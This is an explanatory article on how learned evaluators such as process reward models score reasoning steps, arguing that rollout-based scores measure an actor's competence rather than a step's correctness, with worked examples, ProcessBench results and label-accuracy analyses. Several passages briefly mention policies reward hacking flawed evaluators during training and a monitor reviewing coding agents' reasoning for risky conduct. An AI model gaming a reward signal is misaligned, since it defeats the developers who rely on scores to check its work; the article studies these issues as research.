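# Evaluators that judge the actor's competence instead of the action's correctness

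## Background: policies, value functions and learned evaluators

In machine learning, an evaluator is a system that scores the work of another system or a person, called the actor. It may score a finished answer, one step of a solution, or an action such as running a command on a computer. AI developers rely on evaluators because people cannot check everything that language models write, and developers usually take a high score as a sign that the step is right. Many evaluators instead learn how likely a particular actor is to succeed after taking the step, or how good that actor's work tends to be. These quantities often agree with correctness, so the difference can go unnoticed until the actor changes.

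Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, publishes a small worked example with its step scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday they take a third of them away, paint them white and bring them back. On Sunday they add another 18 pink ones. How many more pink flamingos than white ones are there now? The answer is 24 (30 pink, 6 white). A model's solution has four steps, and the scorer gives each a number between 0 and 1.

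| Step | What the solution states | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday: 18 pink | 0.99 |
| 2 | Saturday: 12 pink plus 6 newly white, so "18 pink" and 6 white | 0.23 |
| 3 | Sunday: 18 + 18 = 36 pink, 6 white | 0.68 |
| 4 | 36 − 6 = 30, so the answer is 30 | 0.94 |

The mistake is in step 2, which counts the six repainted birds twice, and the score drops there. It then rises again, to 0.94 on a step that states a wrong answer. A score of 0.94 is reasonable for the subtraction, since 36 − 6 is 30, but it makes no sense as the probability that the solution ends correctly, because the solution has already ended with a wrong answer. "Correct" can mean several things for a single step, so we need separate terms for them.

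### Policies, states and rollouts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. A policy, written π, is the rule an actor uses to choose its next step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a function from the actor's current state to an action. A language model with fixed weights and settings is one policy, and further training makes it a different one. Since language models choose their words partly at random, a policy usually gives each possible next step a probability.

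*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applies this to written solutions. The state, *s*, is the problem together with all the steps so far, and the action, *a*, is the next step. Taking an action only adds that step to the text, so the only randomness is in what the policy writes. This isn't true for an agent that browses the web, because websites respond in ways it doesn't control. A rollout is one completion of a partly finished solution or task, sampled from a policy. The final reward, *R*, is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Intermediate steps receive no reward.

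### Value, action value and advantage

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average total reward the policy π collects from *s* onward. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the average total reward if the next action is *a* and π chooses every action after that. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better *a* is than what π would typically do in *s*.

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s,a]$$

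$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

This example uses invented numbers for the flamingo problem. After step 1, the solver writes the right second step (12 pink, 6 white) 75% of the time, and from there reaches 24 in 90% of its rollouts. The other 25% of the time it double-counts, and from there it notices the mistake and recovers in only 10%. So Q is 0.9 for the right step and 0.1 for the wrong one, and V is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The right step has an advantage of +0.20 and the wrong one −0.60.

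Those advantages always sum to zero when weighted by how often the solver takes each step, because advantage compares a step's value with the policy's own average at that point. If the solver never double-counted, V at this point would be 0.9 and the same correct step would have an advantage of zero.

Because *R* is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it equals 1. So for a solution with a checkable final answer, $Q^\pi$ is π's success probability, $q^\pi$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a step this way, as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. The formula has no symbol for the policy, but the score still depends on which policy writes the rest of the solution, because a different model would finish it correctly at a different rate.

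The identity holds under two conditions. One is that rewards don't shrink with delay. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a factor of 0.99, under which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Q would then reflect speed as well as success. This rarely matters for language models, because the factor is often 1, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

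The other condition is that there is a final answer to check, which a mathematical proof lacks. *LeanPRM* (2026) treats a proof as correct when every step follows from the ones before it, and takes its step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. One could still define a success probability for proofs as the chance that π completes a proof passing such a check, but only if such a check is available.

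### The evaluators

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from finished solutions, each with one label for whether it reached the right answer. A solution with bad reasoning counts as a success if its answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which developers copy the label onto every token (a word or fragment of a word) and train the model to predict it at each point. The best possible prediction partway through a solution is therefore the chance that the policy behind the training solutions would reach the right answer from there.

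A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built the best-known early example in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They hired people to mark steps as positive, neutral or negative, and released about 800,000 of these labels as the PRM800K dataset. A neutral step was correct and reasonable, while a positive one also had to move the solution forward, so the labels already contained some judgement of progress. Qwen merged the positive and neutral grades when it trained the flamingo scorer on this data. The labels also stop at the first wrong step, so the scorer has almost no guidance on steps like 3 and 4 above.

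The name PRM now covers two different kinds of model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) mentions in a footnote that some researchers use the name for models of step correctness and others for models that behave like value functions. Li and colleagues make the same distinction between "step judges" and "Q-value-style models". Both kinds output a number between 0 and 1 after each step, and the number alone is not enough to tell which kind produced it.

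In reinforcement learning, a critic is a model that estimates $V^\pi$ while π is in training. Its targets come from the current policy's rollouts and change as the policy improves. The critic tracks one actor, so its estimates should not be read as judgments of correctness. Some training methods don't use a critic. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes one of them, GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several rollouts and uses their average reward as the baseline.

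An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. A developer gives it a question and one or more answers, and it writes a verdict or a score, often with reasons. It needs no training for the particular task, so the prompt, rather than a set of labels, defines what its score should mean, to the extent that the model follows the prompt.

A debate judge decides after reading arguments from other models. A weaker judge may be able to supervise stronger debaters if they expose each other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a format in which an opponent criticises a proposer's answer, using code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. Debate beat a baseline without the opponent in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked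 the opponent's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

A monitor checks an actor's behavior for conduct that someone should investigate. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI built one from its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its own coding agents. After a session ends, the monitor reviews the agent's tool use and internal reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people.

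### What the scores are for

The simplest use of an evaluator is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* and the evaluator never errs, best-of-N succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A policy that is right 20% of the time would reach 83% with eight samples.

Real evaluators recover only part of that. When Lightman and colleagues selected from 100 answers to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, their PRM got 72.9% right, their ORM 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%. In a more recent test by Li and colleagues on visual and olympiad mathematics, an ordinary PRM choosing among 16 answers with the strongest of their scorers beat a single attempt by 7.75 percentage points on average. The gain depends a lot on the material, though. On olympiad-level proofs, *LeanPRM*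 found that a scorer trained on PRM800K picked correct proofs at close to chance.

Beam search makes the choice earlier, while the solutions are still unfinished. It keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, scores all the results and retains only the best few. The difference between Q and A affects which ones it retains. Setlur and colleagues described a search with two partial solutions, in which a step from the more promising one lowers its chance of success by 0.05 and a step from the other raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by Q keeps the harmful step and discards the useful one, because Q includes the prospects that the solution had before the step. Setlur and colleagues therefore proposed adding a measure of progress to the score.

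A second use of evaluators is to provide the reward in training. The policy produces an answer, the evaluator scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring steps more likely. Flaws in the evaluator matter much more here than in selection, because the policy can learn to exploit them for a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this happened quickly with a PRM trained on ground-truth labels. Their own PRM, which learned from a language model's probabilities without human labels or an answer key, was more resistant to reward hacking but didn't prevent it entirely.

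A debate judge's verdict can also serve as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had fewer than fifty words for its verdict. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate longest when both sides spoke and the first speaker then replied, and for the shortest time when only one side spoke.

The third use is raising alarms. Someone sets a threshold, and if the score for a step or session crosses it, a person reviews the work or the actor is stopped. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so an evaluator that rates every answer 0.2 too high still picks the same one. With an alarm, the same error could change whether a score crosses the threshold, and so whether anyone reviews the work.

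In all three uses, the person relying on the score has to know what it measures, and step 2 of the flamingo solution shows why that is hard. The double count is a mistake no matter who writes it. The invented solver above recovers from it one time in ten, so the step's success probability is 0.1. If a more careful model that rereads its work continues from the same page and reaches 24 eight times in ten, the success probability becomes 0.8, though the step is unchanged. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes this happening in training labels, where a wrong step earns a high score because the policy later corrects itself, and a sound step earns a low one because the policy later fails. An evaluator's score for a step may therefore reflect the policy's competence rather than the step's correctness.

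## What a score for a step can mean

Suppose a problem asks for the sum 1² + 2² + … + 20², which is 2,870. A solver might begin in one of three ways.

- Step A states that (k + 1)³ − k³ = 3k² + 3k + 1 and proposes adding up both sides for k = 1 to 20. This is valid and leads to the answer in a few lines, but only if the solver sees that almost all the cubes cancel.
- Step B lists the first ten squares, from 1 to 100. This is valid too, but it leaves ten more squares to work out and a long addition.
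- Step C is the same list with a slip in it: 7² = 48.

Two actors continue from each step. The strong one reaches 2,870 from step A 95% of the time, from B 90% (long additions sometimes go wrong) and from C 80%, because it usually notices the slip and repairs it. The weak one reaches it from the same steps 10%, 60% and 2% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they are enough to distinguish five quantities that a step's score might stand for.

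### Step validity

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Steps A and B pass this test and C fails it. The definition doesn't mention an actor, so the verdict is the same whoever wrote the step and whoever has to continue from it. It doesn't mention usefulness either, so "20 is an even number" is a valid step even if it doesn't help the solver.

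Under this definition, it can be unclear whether a step that comes after a mistake is valid. If the solver adds up the ten numbers in step C correctly, the total is 384, but the first ten squares sum to 385. The addition follows from the line above, yet the total is wrong. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the whole solution so far instead of the single step. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version contains it too, so the label can change from right to wrong but never back. Gadetsky and colleagues train their scorer to find only the first wrong step, because what counts as correct becomes ambiguous after it.

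The choice of convention doesn't affect A, B or C, since no step precedes them. But if a label can never return to correct after an error, a solution would still count as wrong even after the solver goes back and corrects 48 to 49. Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis and treat it separately.

### Solvability

A more lenient standard asks only whether a step has ruined the attempt. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, made this precise for tasks that end in either success or failure, such as a robot arm picking up an object. An action is catastrophic if even an optimal policy would have no chance of succeeding after it. Any other action is feasible, or "effective", the word in Irpan's blog post *Off-Policy Classification* (2019). In terms of success probabilities, a step *a* in state *s* is solvable when

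$$\max_{\pi}\, q^{\pi}(s,a) > 0$$

Solvability takes the maximum over all possible policies, so, like validity, it doesn't depend on the particular actor. But step C is invalid and still solvable. Nearly every step of a written solution is solvable, because a solver can always write "that was wrong" and start again. The exceptions are steps that give a wrong final answer or use up the permitted length. Solvability is therefore a poor test of mathematical reasoning, but it may be what an overseer most needs to know when an agent could delete the only copy of a file.

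A successful trial is stronger evidence about solvability than a failed one. If even a weak actor succeeds after an action, an optimal one could have too, so every action in a successful trial was effective. A failed trial doesn't show which action was catastrophic, or whether any was, because the actor may have played badly afterwards or had bad luck. So a developer who labels a step correct as soon as one rollout from it succeeds has shown only that the task can still be solved after that step, which is much weaker than showing that the step is valid.

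Irpan and colleagues used these labels to rate policies. Take a task with *T* steps. Let ε be the chance, averaged over the steps, that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice at a given step, and let *c* be the largest chance that bad luck turns an effective action into a hopeless position. The policy's success rate then satisfies

$$R(\pi) \geq 1 - T(\epsilon + c)$$

With ten steps, ε = 0.01 and no randomness in the task, the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time. Irpan tested a score based on this idea on 15 robot-grasping models, and it correlated imperfectly with how often they grasped real objects. The method first evaluates actions by a standard that doesn't depend on the policy, then evaluates the policy by its actions.

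### Success probability and progress

If a step's score is a probability of success, it depends on the actor as well as the step. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, describe PRMs as models that approximate $q^\pi$. For step A, $q^\pi$ is 0.95 or 0.10, depending on which actor continues from there.

As the actor improves, $q^\pi$ approaches solvability rather than validity. A better actor finishes correctly more often from valid steps, which brings their scores closer to validity, but it also repairs more mistakes. In a written solution, an optimal actor would succeed with certainty from every solvable step, so A, B and C would all score 1 and the scores would no longer show the slip in step C. For $q^\pi$ to match validity exactly, the actor would have to finish correctly from every sound position and never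 recover from an unsound one, and it's hard to imagine a solver that does both.

A step's progress is its advantage, which is its $q^\pi$ minus the actor's average $q^\pi$ at that point. If each actor picks the three steps equally often, that average is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.883 for the strong actor and (0.10 + 0.60 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.24 for the weak one. Step A's progress is therefore 0.95 − 0.883 = +0.067 under the strong actor and 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14 under the weak one.

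The fifth quantity, the actor's average competence, is its success rate over all the problems and steps it meets. It contains no information about any particular step. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume this problem is typical for both actors, so their average competences are also 0.883 and 0.24, respectively.

| | Step A | Step B | Step C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | yes | yes | no |
| Solvable | yes | yes | yes |
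| Success probability, strong actor | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Success probability, weak actor | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Progress, strong actor | +0.067 | +0.017 | −0.083 |
| Progress, weak actor | −0.14 | +0.36 | −0.22 |
| Average competence, strong actor | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| Average competence, weak actor | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The last six rows are all policy-relative: the correct value changes when the actor changes, though the step does not.

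The two actors rank the valid steps in opposite orders. Step A is the strong actor's best start, but it sets the weak actor back even though it is valid. Comparing scores across actors is even more misleading. Step C, which is invalid, scores 0.80 when the strong actor continues, while no valid step scores more than 0.60 when the weak actor does. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any cutoff low enough to accept step A from the weak actor (0.10) also accepts step C from the strong one (0.80).

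The invalid step, C, ranks last in each actor's row, so an evaluator that only compared steps by the same actor would rank it correctly. But if the weak actor succeeded from step A 1% of the time instead of 10%, C would outrank A.

A step's progress also changes with how often the actor chooses each step, even if the actor's chance of success after each one stays the same. If the strong actor started choosing step A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% each, its average chance of success would rise to 0.94 and the progress of step B would fall from +0.017 to −0.04.

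Some researchers have used a change in score as a test of correctness. In a written solution, the average before a step equals the success probability after the previous step, so progress is the difference between two consecutive scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes several ways to judge a step from a reward model's output, one of which subtracts the score at the end of the previous step from the score at the end of the current one. That test would reject step A if it were applied to the weak actor's success probabilities with a cutoff at zero.

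Average competence predicts success rather well across a mix of work from both actors, even though it seems the least useful of the five because it gives all three steps the same number. In the six combinations of actor and step above, the actor's identity accounts for about 75% of the variance in success probability. An evaluator could therefore look accurate on such a mix without having learned anything about the steps.

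### When the actor should count

A policy-relative score can be informative even where it is a faulty measure of validity, because some decisions depend on who will carry them out. A standard example is the cliff-walking task in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018). A walker has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for every move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. It usually makes the move that looks best, but one time in ten it moves at random.

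Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms for learning action values in this task. They differ in how they value the position *s′* that a move leads to:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + Q(s',a')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the move. Q-learning uses the best action available in *s′*, so it estimates values for a walker that never makes a random move. SARSA uses the action the walker takes next, even if it is random, so it estimates values for a walker that sometimes moves at random. Q-learning learned the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. It collected more reward during learning because the walker that followed Q-learning's values occasionally fell off.

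The shortest path takes 13 moves, and ten of its squares lie directly above the cliff. A random move goes in one of four directions, so the walker has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of those squares, or about 22% over all ten. It therefore loses about 22 points on average on the first attempt alone. Walking one row higher takes two extra moves, and a single random move from there can't reach the cliff. The detour is clearly right for a walker that sometimes moves at random, but it loses two points for a walker that never does.

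SARSA and Q-learning are both correct about what they estimate. Sutton and Barto note that both would settle on the path along the edge if the random moves gradually stopped. The detour that SARSA learns to take is better only while the walker keeps making random moves.

Moral philosophers have a similar puzzle called Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith first published in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees to review the paper and does so, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If the professor declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student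 gets no offer. The professor could write the review after agreeing, but would not. Possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best available course of action. They evaluate the act by its best continuation, as Q-learning does. Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because the professor would not write the review after agreeing. They evaluate the act by the continuation this actor would produce, as $q^\pi$ does.

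The usual objection to possibilism is that following it leads to the worst outcome, and a friend who knew the professor would surely advise declining. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, and only a conditional duty to decline, given that no review would follow. The main complaint against actualism is that it lets people off too easily, since the professor's own failing removes the duty to help. Actualism also seems to require the professor both to decline and to agree and write the review, which is impossible. Jackson and Pargetter answered, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that the professor can still do everything required. The only reason to decline was that no review would follow, and the professor would make that false by agreeing and then writing it. The possibilists' reply suggests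 that evaluators could sensibly keep both judgments and attach to the second the condition it depends on.

### The dispute over process reward models

AI researchers disagree about which of these quantities a PRM should measure. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team define a PRM as a deterministic evaluator of whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will succeed later. They object that labelling steps by rollouts makes the PRM work like a value model. In their experiments, PRMs trained on such labels were worse at locating errors than one trained on human labels.

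Setlur and colleagues had already argued that process rewards should help a policy reach right final answers rather than mainly measure correctness, since the policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They propose rewarding progress, measured under a separate prover policy. One of their examples is a solver that only restates the question. The restatement is valid, so a reward for validity would give it full marks. A capable actor's probability of success would also be high, because that actor was going to succeed anyway. Progress is zero, which seems right because the step achieves nothing.

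That is a good argument against rewarding a policy for every valid step, since the policy could learn to pad its solutions. It doesn't show that progress can find errors, but Setlur and colleagues don't need it to. Zhang and colleagues, however, want a score that can be used to find where the reasoning went wrong. Step A's low score under the weak actor is useful if that actor has to finish the problem, but misleading if someone wants to know whether the identity is true.

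Papers from 2026 still differ on what a step's score should estimate. Jia and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues aim to estimate correctness, while Li and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues aim to estimate the probability of success. Li and colleagues train their model on success probability but test it partly on how well it detects wrong steps. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), introduces a PRM as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct", then gives a formula for the probability that the step is correct. Usefulness and correctness can differ, since step A is correct for every actor but useful only to one that can finish it.

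Even when the definition is clear, the model may not learn it. Jia and colleagues define errors by validity, but they train only on final-answer labels and count any solution with a right answer as free of errors. If a solver wrote 7² = 48 and later made a second slip that cancelled the first, the model would be trained on a wrong solution labeled as error-free.

### Why changing the actor should cause errors

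These distinctions lead to a general argument about evaluators that learn from outcomes.

1. An evaluator that learns from the outcomes of rollouts learns $q^\pi$ for the policy π that wrote them. This is exact only with unlimited data and perfect training. A real evaluator may also use validity as a clue, because valid steps tend to succeed more often.
2. Success probability differs from validity, by an amount that depends on how often the actor recovers from wrong steps or fails after sound ones.
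3. Developers use evaluators with other policies. According to Qiao and colleagues, a strong policy often produces the rollouts for a PRM's labels, and a weaker one then relies on its scores. Further training also turns a policy into a different one.
4. The evaluator will therefore misjudge some steps. Its scores will be wrong as forecasts for the new actor, and they were never reliable verdicts on validity for the old one.

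Qiao and colleagues split the forecasting error into two parts. If $r$ is the evaluator's score, π₁ the policy behind its labels and π₂ the policy that now uses it, then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

Better training on the same labels can reduce the first bracket, which is ordinary prediction error, but it can't change the second, which comes entirely from the change of actor. Even an evaluator that predicted the strong actor's chances perfectly would overstate the weak actor's chance from step A by 0.85.

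To check for this, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on a public set of rollout labels for visual mathematics problems. They had a small model, InternVL2.5-2B, write 16 continuations from each partial solution and compared its success rate with the PRM's scores. The scores were too high on average on held-out problems from one of the PRM's training datasets, and the bias was larger on MathVision, a benchmark that wasn't in its training data. Unfamiliar problems also increase ordinary prediction error, so the change of actor may not explain all of the difference.

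The A and B example shows that inflated scores can change the ranking of steps, which would not happen if every score were too high by the same amount. An evaluator with the strong actor's values would score A above B, and if the weak actor chose A as a result, its chance of success would fall from 60% to 10%.

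## Step labels made by letting a model finish the solution

A process reward model needs a label for every step it trains on, and human labels take a lot of work. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. They removed the labels used for quality checks and the steps that a labeller couldn't finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To pass the initial screening test, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

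About 95% of the labels come from a second phase. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) says that in this phase the researchers sampled several solutions to each problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and gave people the most convincing wrong ones to label. The choice of steps to label depended on one solver and one PRM, although a person's verdict on a step doesn't depend on which solver wrote it.

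*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with a language model that finishes the solution. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, a method for game-playing programs that can rate a position by playing many games from it to the end. The labels therefore reflect the probability of reaching the correct answer from a step, rather than whether the step is valid.

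### How the labelling works

The method needs problems with known answers and a completer, the model that produces the rollouts.

1. Take a written solution and cut it off after some step.
2. Give the completer the problem and everything before the cut, and sample K completions.
3. Compare the final answer of each completion, $a_j$, with the known answer, $a^*$.
4. Turn the results into a label. The soft label is the share of completions that are correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 if none is.
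5. Do this for every step of every solution, then train the PRM to predict the labels.

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Shao and colleagues used K = 8 and LLemma-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as the completer. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 270,000 to MATH (competition problems). They trained on hard labels mostly for convenience, because the PRM could then be an ordinary language model that writes one of two special words after each step.

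When the resulting PRM chose among 256 answers from DeepSeek-67B, it got 47.0% of 500 MATH problems right, against 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. As a training reward, it raised Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. It also selected better answers on MATH than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Shao and colleagues offer two reasons: their dataset was four times larger, and GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K, while the PRMs were choosing among solutions written by LLaMA models.

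Researchers still label steps this way. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the method to models that write software tests, but uses a different rule for step 4. It compares the success rate after a step with the rate before it, or uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5 for the first step and when the earlier rate was zero.

### Two kinds of wrong label

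A completer can fail after a valid step or recover from an invalid one. Suppose it finishes correctly from a valid but difficult step 5% of the time. With K = 8 completions, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁸, so the hard label marks the valid step as incorrect 66% of the time. If the completer repairs an invalid step 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, so the hard label marks the invalid step as correct 94% of the time.

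| | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step, finished 5% of the time: chance of the label "wrong" | 81% | 66% | 4% |
| Invalid step, repaired 30% of the time: chance of the label "right" | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

As the number of completions K grows, the hard label rejects fewer valid steps but accepts more invalid ones. It comes closer to recording whether this completer can ever succeed from the step, which is close to solvability. Soft labels don't help with this pair of steps either. They settle at 0.05 for the valid step and 0.30 for the invalid one, so any cutoff that accepts the valid step also accepts the invalid one.

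A better completer marks fewer correct steps wrong, but it also misses more errors. In the sum-of-squares example, the strong actor would label all three steps "right" almost every time, including step C, which contains a slip. The weak actor would usually catch the slip, but it would also mark the correct step A wrong 43% of the time.

Shao and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand to see how often real labels were wrong. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at K = 4. Accuracy fell as K rose further, which they attributed to false positives. Larger completers gave better labels.

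*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard labels with the human ones in PRM800K and found much lower accuracy, between 61% and 67% for seven different completers. Size didn't help there, since a general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63% and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66%. The two results are compatible if a larger completer mainly fails less often on easy problems, while its ability to repair mistakes also matters on harder ones. People changed only 46 of the 450 software-testing labels, or about 10%, but they were reviewing existing labels, which probably made agreement more likely.

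*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested four completers on solutions in which experts had marked the first mistake. When a completer rarely solved a problem on its own, its labels tended to put the first mistake too early, because it failed even after correct steps. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that put the mistake too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, where it could correct the mistake. For a Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly across problems.

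### ProcessBench

The expert labels in that comparison come from *ProcessBench*, the standard test of whether an evaluator can find a mistake. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) on Alibaba's Qwen team built it from 3,400 solutions to problems in GSM8K, MATH and two mostly olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Because models break their text into paragraphs differently, the team had another model divide every solution into steps of a more even size. Half of the solutions for each of the four problem sets have the right final answer.

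The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and worked with a reference solution. They looked for the earliest error, which could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three people marked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three agreed. It discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which three never agreed, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions it kept, the first three annotators agreed only 48% of the time.

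An evaluator has to name the first wrong step or say that there isn't one. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and *b* the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

An evaluator that passes everything has *b* = 100% and *a* = 0%, so it scores zero. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a cutoff.

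The annotations also showed that, among solutions with right final answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This is a problem for rollout labels, because a rollout counts as a success whenever its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. Zheng and colleagues add that such labels depend heavily on the model that writes the rollouts, so they may not indicate whether another model's steps are correct.

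### The Qwen team's comparison

In January 2025 the same team, Zhang and colleagues, published the most detailed comparison of step labels. They began by trying to make rollout labels work at scale. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters write six to eight solutions to each. They sampled eight completions from every step, using a model of the same size as the one that wrote the solution. They discarded everything after the first step labelled wrong, and trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft ones.

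Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the much smaller PRM800K scored 56.5. The team then compared labels from rollouts, people, and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each step directly. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight answers to each problem from seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

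| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | Omni-MATH part only | Best-of-8, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, which have the same problems and solutions but different labels. With the judge's labels, scores were 6.4 points higher on average and 16 higher on Omni-MATH, but lower on GSM8K, at 60.9 against 74.0 with rollout labels. That fits the arithmetic above, since a good completer rarely fails after a correct step in an easy problem. PRM800K differs from the other datasets in its solutions as well as its labels, so not all of its lead is due to human judgement. Its labels also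 stop at the first mistake, which is what ProcessBench tests models on finding.

On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts located the error in only 13% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 59% of the correct ones. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If a completer succeeds 20% of the time from each of five valid steps, the chance that at least one of them is labeled "wrong" is 60%.

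An outcome reward model (ORM) did about as well as the rollout-trained PRM. Zhang and colleagues fed their 72-billion-parameter ORM one step at a time, and it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench. The ORM was ten times larger than the PRM but had never trained on step labels. We would expect this result if rollout labels mostly teach a PRM to forecast the final answer.

#### Why the order reverses on best-of-8

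The ranking of Qwen's three label sources is reversed on best-of-8, with rollouts at 65.9%, the judge at 65.3% and people at 64.9%. The spread is only one percentage point and none of the three beat majority vote, which got 66.2%, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 checking only the final answer. A PRM gets no credit for marking down a right answer because of its faulty reasoning, and it loses a point if it then picks a wrong answer with cleaner reasoning.

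They tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. Their PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of these on average, while the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found it in 3.8%. Every public PRM they tested found the error in under 50%, except two that the team trained with another method, described below.

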